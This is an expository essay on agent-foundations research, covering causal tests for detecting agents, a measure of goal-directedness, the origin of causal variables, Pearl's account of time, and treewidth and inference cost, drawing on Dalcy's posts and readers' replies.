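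*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, even though you could describe it as choosing its size to stop the water, because the rock would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The mouse can't see the cheese, and it slips the wrong way on ice 25% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will start going left. It will also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slips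 the wrong way.

To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter makes its chance of getting the cheese independent of its position. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a means of getting the cheese. Its response to where the cheese is can't be explained as a means to something else, because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model. The experimenter also checks that the mouse stops adapting when its choices have no effects. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that finds decisions and goals in a causal graph and groups them into agents. They prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under several assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change.

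Dalcy found this account the most enlightening of those they had read, and listed the problems to solve before anyone could use it on real systems. The first problem on the list was the lack of any learning process. The agents in the theorem switch immediately to their new best policies, while real agents take time to reach them and may never do so.

Dalcy next considered the distinction between a policy and the mechanism that sets it. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent, but that the policy together with its training process is. Similarly, a thermostat wouldn't adapt to a heater that cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Dalcy tested this with three cases. In the first, a policy trained with the cheese always on the left goes left whatever happens, and Dalcy agreed that it isn't an agent.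 In the second, the policy observes where the cheese is and goes towards it, so it adapts when the cheese moves. In the third, a language model with fixed weights acts in a simulated world, detects that gravity has weakened, and adjusts its movements by reasoning. Dalcy thought the last two should count as agents.

The second case is weaker than Dalcy suggests, because the policy adapts to where things are but not to what its actions do. It follows one rule, which is to go where the cheese is. Moving the cheese changes what the policy sees, but the rule stays the same. If you reverse the controls, so that "left" moves it right, it will walk away from the cheese every time.

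The third case is difficult because the language model could notice the reversed controls and compensate. If you treat its response to every possible history as the policy, the policy never changes and the model isn't an agent. But if you treat its current plan as the policy and its reasoning as the mechanism that sets the plan, the model is an agent. You could do the same with a person. Dalcy concluded that the verdict depends on a division that the method takes as given, and doubted whether this was the right way to frame the problem. David Abel and colleagues argue similarly in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference.

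One way to reduce the arbitrariness is to state the period over which a system adapts. The language model adapts within a conversation, a policy in training adapts over many episodes, and a thermostat adapts when the company designs a new model. Asking how quickly a system adapts, and to which changes, would also help with Dalcy's complaint that the algorithm has no degrees of agency. The algorithm currently labels a variable as a decision if it responds even slightly. Dalcy suggested measuring how strongly the variables respond, and wanted a way to represent agents made of smaller agents.

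The algorithm also needs suitable variables. If each variable in a model of Minecraft describes one location, no variable is an agent, because the players move around. Dalcy guessed that the algorithm would then label everything an agent. This is the grasshopper problem again, and interventions don't solve it. Dalcy added that discovering causal graphs rarely works in practice with many noisy variables. Interventions are at least easy on digital systems, where you can change one thing and rerun everything.

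The test also measures only behaviour. The gardener who reads switching points off a card would pass it, because they change policy whenever the weather's mechanism changes.

### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer the degrees that Dalcy found missing. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has goals to the extent that assuming so helps you predict it. For a given utility function, they consider each level of expected utility that a policy could reach and take the most random policy that reaches it. These policies represent agents of every level of skill that pursue this utility and nothing else. The score is how much better the best of them predicts the system's actions than random guessing does. For one decision with n options, it is

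max_m E[log₂ m(action | observation)] − log₂(1/n),

where m ranges over those policies and the average is over what the system actually does.

Suppose a system with two buttons always presses the left one. If the left button is worth 1 and the right 0, always pressing left is the only way to get 1, so the matching policy predicts every press with certainty and the score is 1 bit. If both buttons are worth 1, every policy does equally well, and the most random one presses each button half the time, so the score is 0. With three buttons of which two are equally good, always pressing one of the good ones scores 0.58 bits out of a possible 1.58. The score also depends on skill, so a system that presses the better of two buttons only 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits.

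Dalcy reviewed an early version in July 2024. They liked that the worst possible policy scores as high as the best possible one, because an AI that wants the exact opposite of what people want should count as highly goal-directed when measured against human values. But they noticed that the top score requires the optimal policy to be unique, and they weren't sure that the score declines smoothly for nearly optimal policies. They also found the reason for using the most random policies unclear, and thought the proof that the score can't be negative was wrong, because the penalty for a bad prediction has no limit.

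One of the authors agreed that the proof was "indeed nonsense" and replaced it. The claim is true, because random guessing is always an available policy and scores exactly 0. The author defended the role of uniqueness. If many policies are optimal, following one of them is weaker evidence of a goal, and if all are optimal, it is no evidence. The author also recalled that the score rises with utility for any policy that does better than chance. This is correct at least for a single decision, where the score depends only on the policy's expected utility. A system that presses the better button 99% of the time scores 0.92 bits, so the score doesn't jump as the system approaches perfection.

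A small change in the utility function can make the score jump. If the left button is worth 1 and the right 0.999, always pressing left still scores the full 1 bit, because rescaling a utility function doesn't affect the score. If the buttons are worth the same, the score drops to 0. The measure therefore can't distinguish a strong preference from a trivial one.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small grid world with a cliff and a goal. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, since reaching the goal became weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they used a neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the same behaviour, the score stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like it was pursuing a narrower goal.

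Dalcy's most important criticism, that the measure isn't causal and would count the rock in the pipe as goal-directed, is only partly fair. MacDermott and colleagues do use a causal model, and they prove that a system scores 0 for any utility it can't affect. But they don't test whether the system would adapt. A rock that could have been either of two sizes and fits the pipe scores 1 bit. If the pipe is equally likely to be either width and the rock stays the same, it scores 0. Enough variety in the situations rules out an accidental fit, as the bullets did for the glider, but somebody again has to choose the situations. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about shifts in distribution, and suggest that interventions could separate true goals from spurious ones. They also warn that almost any fixed behaviour looks perfectly goal-directed if the utility function can refer to the actions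 themselves, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell you little.

Tom Everitt, who worked on both *Discovering Agents* and this measure, took a more practical approach with colleagues in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They estimated how well each model could do a task from its skill at the separate steps, then compared that with how well it actually did. Most models did not fully use their abilities. This answers the objection that such measurements don't scale to real systems, but the researchers supplied the goal and already knew what the agent was, so their work didn't solve Dalcy's problem of detecting agents.

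### Whether boundaries need game theory or values

A reader doubted that any technical definition of a boundary would work unless it came from game theory. The reader saw boundaries as a norm that agents adopt because it helps them deal with one another, and added that such a norm wouldn't protect anyone too weak to matter to the stronger party. Protecting them would require the stronger party to care about others' autonomy. The reader thought people couldn't formally define that, just as they can't formally define good translation, so an AI would have to learn it.

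Dalcy agreed that boundaries must eventually connect to game theory and thought *Discovering Agents* was the most promising way to connect them. They still found it plausible that you could define a boundary without mentioning preferences, then look for preferences only in systems that have one. That order seems reasonable for detection, but it doesn't answer the reader's point about protection. Low infiltration is a poor measure of whether somebody has respected a person, because a surgeon crosses a patient's boundary with permission, and a convincing lie can be heard like any other sentence.

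## Causal models, the direction of time and the cost of computing

The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* needs a causal graph with suitable variables before it can find agents. In August 2024 Dalcy published two posts about where such a graph could come from, asking in one why arrows inferred from statistics so often match real causes and in the other what makes a variable fit to appear in a causal model.

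### Why statistical arrows match causes

*Why do Minimal Bayes Nets often correspond to Causal Models of Reality?* starts from Pearl's method of inferring causal graphs from observation alone, which needs two assumptions. One is minimality, which means preferring, among the graphs that can reproduce the data, one that can reproduce as little else as possible. The lawn's three-arrow graph can reproduce any distribution over its variables, while the two-arrow graph can reproduce only those in which rain and the sprinkler are independent. When both fit the data, the two-arrow graph is therefore preferred.

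A graph with no unnecessary arrows isn't necessarily causal. *Bayesian Networks Aren’t Necessarily Causal*, another LessWrong post, follows a textbook procedure that adds variables one at a time and draws only the arrows each new variable needs from those already there. If rain is added last, no arrow can leave it, so the graph can't show rain causing anything. Finding the causal graph requires comparing graphs built in different orders, as Pearl does.

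Pearl's other assumption, stability (also called faithfulness), is that every independence in the data follows from the graph and not from an exact coincidence among the probabilities. A variable that records whether two fair coins match violates this assumption, because both coins affect it but it is independent of each one. If the coins land heads 60% of the time, the independence disappears, because the chance of a match is then 60% when the first coin shows heads and 40% when it shows tails.

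Dalcy found both assumptions reasonable but couldn't see why they should reveal anything about interventions. Pearl only conjectures that the statistical order of the variables usually agrees with their order in time, perhaps because people have chosen variables for which the two agree. Dalcy found this unsatisfying. A reader asked in reply what Dalcy meant by "recover" and "express", and Dalcy's own notes that autumn gave most of an answer.

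Inference from statistics can recover causal arrows because causal mechanisms produced the statistics. If each mechanism in the world has its own independent source of randomness, the joint distribution factorizes according to the causal graph, so that graph can reproduce the data. If there are also no coincidences, the graph implies exactly the independencies that the data contain.

Faithfulness therefore matters more than it seems to, and it is least safe to assume for the systems Dalcy cares about. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather. Heat leaks through the walls, but the heater cancels the leak, so the room's temperature is nearly independent of the temperature outside. Any agent that successfully holds something steady creates this kind of cancellation on purpose.

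### Time as the order of the arrows

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, has called Pearl's view of time "the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein". Dalcy couldn't find that view spelled out in Pearl's book, so they tried to spell it out themselves in *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl’s Theory of Time* (14 November 2024), which carries the warning "metaphysics". On their reading, time is the order of the arrows in a Bayes net that captures all and only the independencies in a distribution.

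Some arrows have no fixed direction. Suppose A affects B and B affects C, so that A and C are independent once you know B. Reversing both arrows changes nothing, because

P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | b) = P(c) × P(b | c) × P(a | b).

A graph in which B affects both A and C also fits equally well.

In another example, two fair coins control a light that is on if either shows heads. The coins are independent until you see that the light is on, just as rain and the sprinkler are independent until you see the wet grass. The light is on three times in four, so seeing it on raises the chance that the first coin shows heads to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3. Learning that the second coin shows heads brings that chance back to 1/2. Reversing either arrow would make the coins dependent in general and independent given the light, the opposite of what happens. If faithfulness holds, both arrows must therefore point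 to the light, which makes it a collider.

A collider can also determine the direction of other arrows. Suppose moths tend to gather when the light is on. If the arrow ran from the moths to the light, the moths would be another cause of the light, independent of the coins, and seeing them would not change the chance of heads. Seeing them does raise the chance of heads, so the arrow runs from the light to the moths. Thomas Verma and Pearl published an algorithm in 1990 that uses this kind of reasoning, and researchers later found four rules that orient every arrow whose direction the independencies determine.

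A reader traced the idea back to Hans Reichenbach's book *The Direction of Time* and objected that independencies can't determine causal order, since a chain implies the same independencies in either direction. Dalcy replied that colliders determine the direction of some arrows. That is correct, but chains have no colliders, which is a problem for a theory of time. If you record the weather on 20 successive days, and each day's weather depends only on the day before, you get a chain. The independencies would be the same if any of the 20 days were the starting point, with arrows running outwards from it. More variables would help. If volcanic ash independently affects the weather on day 10, it forms a collider there with the weather on day 9, and this fixes every arrow from day 9 onwards. The reader also asked whether all the correlations in the universe would be enough to recover its familiar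 causal structure, which is still an open question.

Hidden causes are a worse problem. Suppose a four-sided die numbered 0 to 3 is rolled. A lamp lights at once unless the roll is 0, and an hour later two screens show the two binary digits of the roll. The digits behave like two independent fair coins, and the lamp is on exactly when at least one digit is 1. The statistics are the same as for the coins and the light, so the same reasoning wrongly puts the screens before the lamp. Versions of the algorithm that allow for hidden causes conclude only that the lamp doesn't affect the screens, which is correct but leaves the time order open.

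Dalcy wrote the note while reading about factored space models, which developed from Garrabrant's earlier work on finite factored sets. These models describe each possible state of the world as a combination of separate factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap, and one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. If the two coins are the factors, the first coin's history is just that coin and the light's history is both coins, so the first coin comes before the light.

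Dalcy argues that this has the same form as Pearl's theory but covers any variable you can define from the factors, including ones nobody drew in the graph, such as whether the coins match. That variable's history is both coins, so it comes after each of them and at the same time as the light. It also isn't structurally independent of either coin, because structural independence must hold for any probabilities of the factors.

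The order still depends on the choice of factors. If the die's two digits are the factors, the screens come before the lamp. If the whole roll is a single factor, all three variables have the same history and none comes first. Loading the die could show which description is better, because the digits of a loaded die are usually not independent. But that is an intervention, and the theory was supposed to let us infer the order of events in time from observation alone.

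### What makes a good causal variable

Dalcy's other August post, *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, explains a 2017 paper by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues. Dalcy uses the paper's cholesterol example without claiming that the medicine is accurate. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Suppose the risk score is LDL minus HDL. One diet sets total cholesterol to 200 with 150 of LDL and 50 of HDL, for a score of 100. Another reaches the same total with 120 and 80, for a score of 40. Setting total cholesterol to 200 therefore has no single effect, and studies that use different diets will contradict each other. If a disease depended only on the total, total cholesterol would be a good variable for studying it.

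Rubenstein and colleagues give the formal condition for an exact map from a detailed causal model to a coarse one, the kind of map Dalcy later wanted for structural theorems. If τ maps states and ω maps interventions, the condition is that for every allowed intervention i on the detailed model,

P(coarse state is y, after ω(i)) = P(detailed state is some x with τ(x) = y, after i).

Every coarse intervention must also correspond to an intervention in the detailed model. If one detailed intervention extends another by setting more variables, its coarse version must extend the other's coarse version. For agents inside a neural network in training, the detailed model has a variable for every weight at every training step. "Change the agent's policy" then has a clear meaning only if all the weight edits that count as that change have the same effect on the coarse variables.

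This raises another difficulty for the idea that arrows give the order of time. Suppose two neighbours each water their lawns for one hour plus half the time the other watered the day before. Both settle at two hours. If one of them always waters for four hours instead, the other settles at three. In the day-by-day model, every arrow runs from one day to the next. In the model of long-run habits, which satisfies the condition, each neighbour affects the other, so the arrows form a loop and can't put the variables in any order.

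The condition grounds one model in another, which may then need grounding itself. Dalcy noticed this possible regress and stops it at a model people already trust, such as physics or a computation. This works better for neural networks than for most things, because their computation is fully known. But the condition only tests variables that somebody has already proposed, and it is easy to meet. Both the detailed model itself and a model whose only variable never changes meet it. Dalcy adds, following Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, that a model can meet the condition without being simpler in any intuitive sense.

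Something else has to favour variables that are both coarse and useful. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024) propose a formal theory in which the best variables compress the environment optimally for someone making decisions. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that the formalism doesn't determine which variables to use, and that choosing them takes the sort of close knowledge John Snow gained by going door to door during London's 1854 cholera outbreak. A choice that depends on the investigator's purposes is acceptable in medicine but less so in agent detection, where two investigators with different purposes might find different agents in the same network.

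In the comments on *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a researcher who works with one of Rubenstein's co-authors called this problem one of the main reasons Pearl's framework probably won't make a good mathematical theory of agency. Another reader replied that any account of what would happen "if X were true" has the same problem, because X could be true in many ways and nobody has a principled method of weighting them. The reply seems right. "If your cholesterol were 200" is ambiguous in ordinary English too, and Rubenstein's condition at least identifies the cases where the ambiguity doesn't matter.

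### When exact inference is cheap

An agent with a correct model still has to compute something from it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that the amount of work a computation takes matters philosophically as well as practically. In July 2024 Dalcy was more sceptical of the standard complexity classes, which group problems by how the computation needed for their hardest cases grows. They thought these classes were too coarse to show what makes a particular case hard.

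*When Are Results from Computational Complexity Not Too Coarse?* uses Bayes nets as its example. You can turn a logical formula made of many short conditions into a Bayes net by using a fair coin for each true-or-false variable and adding a final variable that is on when every condition holds. The final variable has a positive probability of being on exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies all the conditions. Checking whether a probability in a Bayes net is positive is therefore NP-complete, so a method that is fast for every net would also quickly solve a huge range of problems for which nobody has a method that is always fast.

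Many nets are easy all the same. Suppose 20 two-valued variables form a chain, and you want the probabilities for the last one. The direct method adds up the probabilities of all the joint states, of which there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. But the chain is fully described by the starting probabilities and 19 tables of four numbers each, and you can work along it one link at a time:

P(x₂) = Σ P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁), summing over the values of x₁.

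You then use P(x₂) to get P(x₃), and so on. Each link takes four multiplications and two additions, which makes 76 multiplications and 38 additions in all.

You can also remove variables one at a time from other graphs, but each removal links the variables that interacted with the removed one, so the tables may grow. Treewidth is one less than the largest number of variables you have to handle together in the best removal order. It is 1 for a chain. The computation needed for inference grows exponentially with treewidth, but only in proportion to the number of variables if treewidth stays fixed.

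Dalcy's definition of treewidth ignores the directions of the graph's arrows, but it should also link any variables that point to the same one. If 19 coins control one light, the graph without arrowheads is a star, which has treewidth 1, but the light's table needs an entry for each of the 524,288 ways the coins can fall. Linking the coins to one another gives the correct treewidth of 19.

Dalcy conjectures that nature has low treewidth, and that this is why creatures like us can reason with probabilities and thrive. Local physics doesn't guarantee low treewidth. A 100-by-100 grid in which each cell interacts only with its neighbours has a treewidth of 100, and if each cell can take two values, exact inference needs tables of around 2¹⁰⁰ entries. The conjecture is more plausible for the coarse models people use to think about nature. People also use approximations, which is one of the reasons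 Dalcy gives why hardness results may matter little in practice.

One reader warned that many NP-complete problems have no such helpful parameter. Their example was the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains k people who all know one another. Under a standard assumption, every method slows down so badly as k grows that fixing k doesn't make the problem manageable in the way that fixing treewidth does for inference. Dalcy replied that you can translate any NP-complete problem into a Bayes net and use the treewidth of that net as the parameter. The reader conceded, though their warning is correct when the parameter is k. It doesn't apply to the treewidth of the network of acquaintances, because cliques are easy to find in a network of low treewidth.

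Dalcy also saw that the existence of a parameter proves little. They asked whether a translated parameter means anything in its new setting, and whether cases that are easy in practice score low on it. Treewidth does poorly on the second test for logical formulas, since some are easy to solve without having low treewidth. Without tests like these the proposal would be empty, because you could always use the time a problem takes to solve as the parameter.

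Another reader cited the best evidence for the proposal, a 1998 result by Mikkel Thorup. Thorup showed that the graph of possible paths through a C program has a treewidth of at most 6, however long the program is, if it contains no "goto" instructions, which jump to arbitrary places. Some methods for checking and optimising programs rely on this. But programmers avoid "goto" partly to keep their code readable, so low treewidth may be more common in things people design than in nature.

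### The gap between possible and practical methods

In a note dated 25 November 2024, on the same page as *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time*, Dalcy builds on a post by the LessWrong writer Diffractor. Work on a foundational problem often starts with philosophy, then moves to a solution that needs infinite computing power, a finite but hopelessly slow one, one whose running time grows at a tolerable rate, and finally a practical one. Dalcy thinks progress most often stalls between the hopelessly slow method and the tolerable one, because the two can work in opposite ways.

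Levin search is a typical slow method. It runs every possible program at once, gives shorter programs a larger share of the time, and checks each answer. Levin recalls noticing that constructions like those used to define the complexity of information can solve any search problem in optimal time, up to a constant factor. That factor can make the search impractical. If a program 100 bits long solves a problem in a microsecond, Levin search needs up to about 2¹⁰⁰ microseconds, or 40 million billion years. AIXItl applies a similar search to an agent's choice of actions, within limits on the length and running time of the programs.

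Logical induction gives probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where every efficient betting strategy is a trader, and sets them so that no trader who risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

All three methods have attractive guarantees because the programs they try include a good one, but the guarantees don't explain why that program is good. Given the 20-variable chain, Levin search would eventually run the link-by-link method without teaching an observer anything about chains. A person designing that method has to notice that the distribution splits into links.

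Dalcy asked GPT for an example of crossing the gap and got error-correcting codes. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that codes can carry messages through noise almost without error at any rate below a certain limit. His argument uses randomly chosen codewords, and decoding a 500-bit message by direct comparison means checking 2⁵⁰⁰ of them. Turbo codes, invented in the 1990s, are practical and come close to Shannon's limit. They also complicate the account of treewidth, because their decoders take a method that is exact on trees and apply it to graphs with loops, where it is approximate but works very well.

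The note helped Dalcy explain their doubts about algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of programs. By "structure" Dalcy usually means the kind of insight that closes this gap, and they suspect the theory is mainly useful at the earlier stages. A defender of program length as a measure of agent structure had argued in October that every other computable description is a restricted kind of program, so anyone worried by the theory's problems could use a language without unlimited loops. That would make the quantities computable, but it wouldn't much reduce the computation needed for the search, since there would be 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits to try.

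Another reader agreed with Dalcy and said that the core question of learning theory is how our world is special, but thought that calling it a single gap understates how many questions it includes. Dalcy also reports that Vanessa Kosoy, a learning theory researcher, attributes much of the gap in that field to a poor understanding of deep learning. Kosoy considers it less urgent because mainstream researchers already work on it.

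Deep learning also counts against Dalcy's claim that efficient methods require real understanding. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) recasts Levin's guarantees with language models in place of a universal computer, for tasks whose answers can be checked. In Levin's scheme, the search time depends on the share of running time that the right program gets. If a trained model gives it a share of one in a thousand instead of one in 2¹⁰⁰, the search takes a thousand times as long as the program itself, which is often feasible. Training has then found exploitable patterns without anyone knowing what they are. An efficient method must exploit structure, but its designers needn't understand that structure, although Dalcy's kind of theory still requires them to.

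### What a network makes usable

In January 2025 Dalcy asked how to think about information in neural networks. A trained network with fixed weights is normally deterministic, so if its inputs and internal activations are continuous, the mutual information between them can be infinite. A reversible layer preserves all the information about the input, even if its weights are random and it seems to do nothing useful. Shannon's measures therefore don't seem to capture what the network computes.

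Commenters pointed out that you have to say which variables you mean and what you already know. If you treat the weights as uncertain, or add a little noise, the quantities become finite. For example, an activation that ranges from 0 to 1 can carry about 6.6 bits if you can distinguish differences of 0.01. If the next layer shrinks it a thousandfold, you can no longer tell its values apart, even though the step is reversible in theory. Dalcy came to think that dividing activations into bins, which had seemed arbitrary, captures something real. Dalcy still wanted to study one particular network, and averaging over all the networks that training might have produced could blur the circuit of interest, so they were drawn to averaging only over networks close to the trained one.

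Limited precision is only part of the problem. Suppose the input is 20 random bits and the task is to tell whether the number of 1s is odd. The bits determine the answer, so they contain 1 bit of Shannon information about it. But a reader that can only take a weighted sum of the bits and turn it into a probability can't do better than guessing. If a network computes the answer and stores it in a single activation, the same reader can recover it every time. The Shannon information stays at 1 bit, but the information this reader can use rises from 0 to 1 bit.

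Dalcy mentioned a measure of this kind, V-information, which counts only what a chosen class of predictors can extract, but worried that the choice of class seems arbitrary. Here, a slightly better reader can get the whole answer from the raw input by going through the bits in order and tracking whether the count so far is odd, which takes only 19 updates after the first bit. Any measure of usable information therefore depends on how much the reader can compute.
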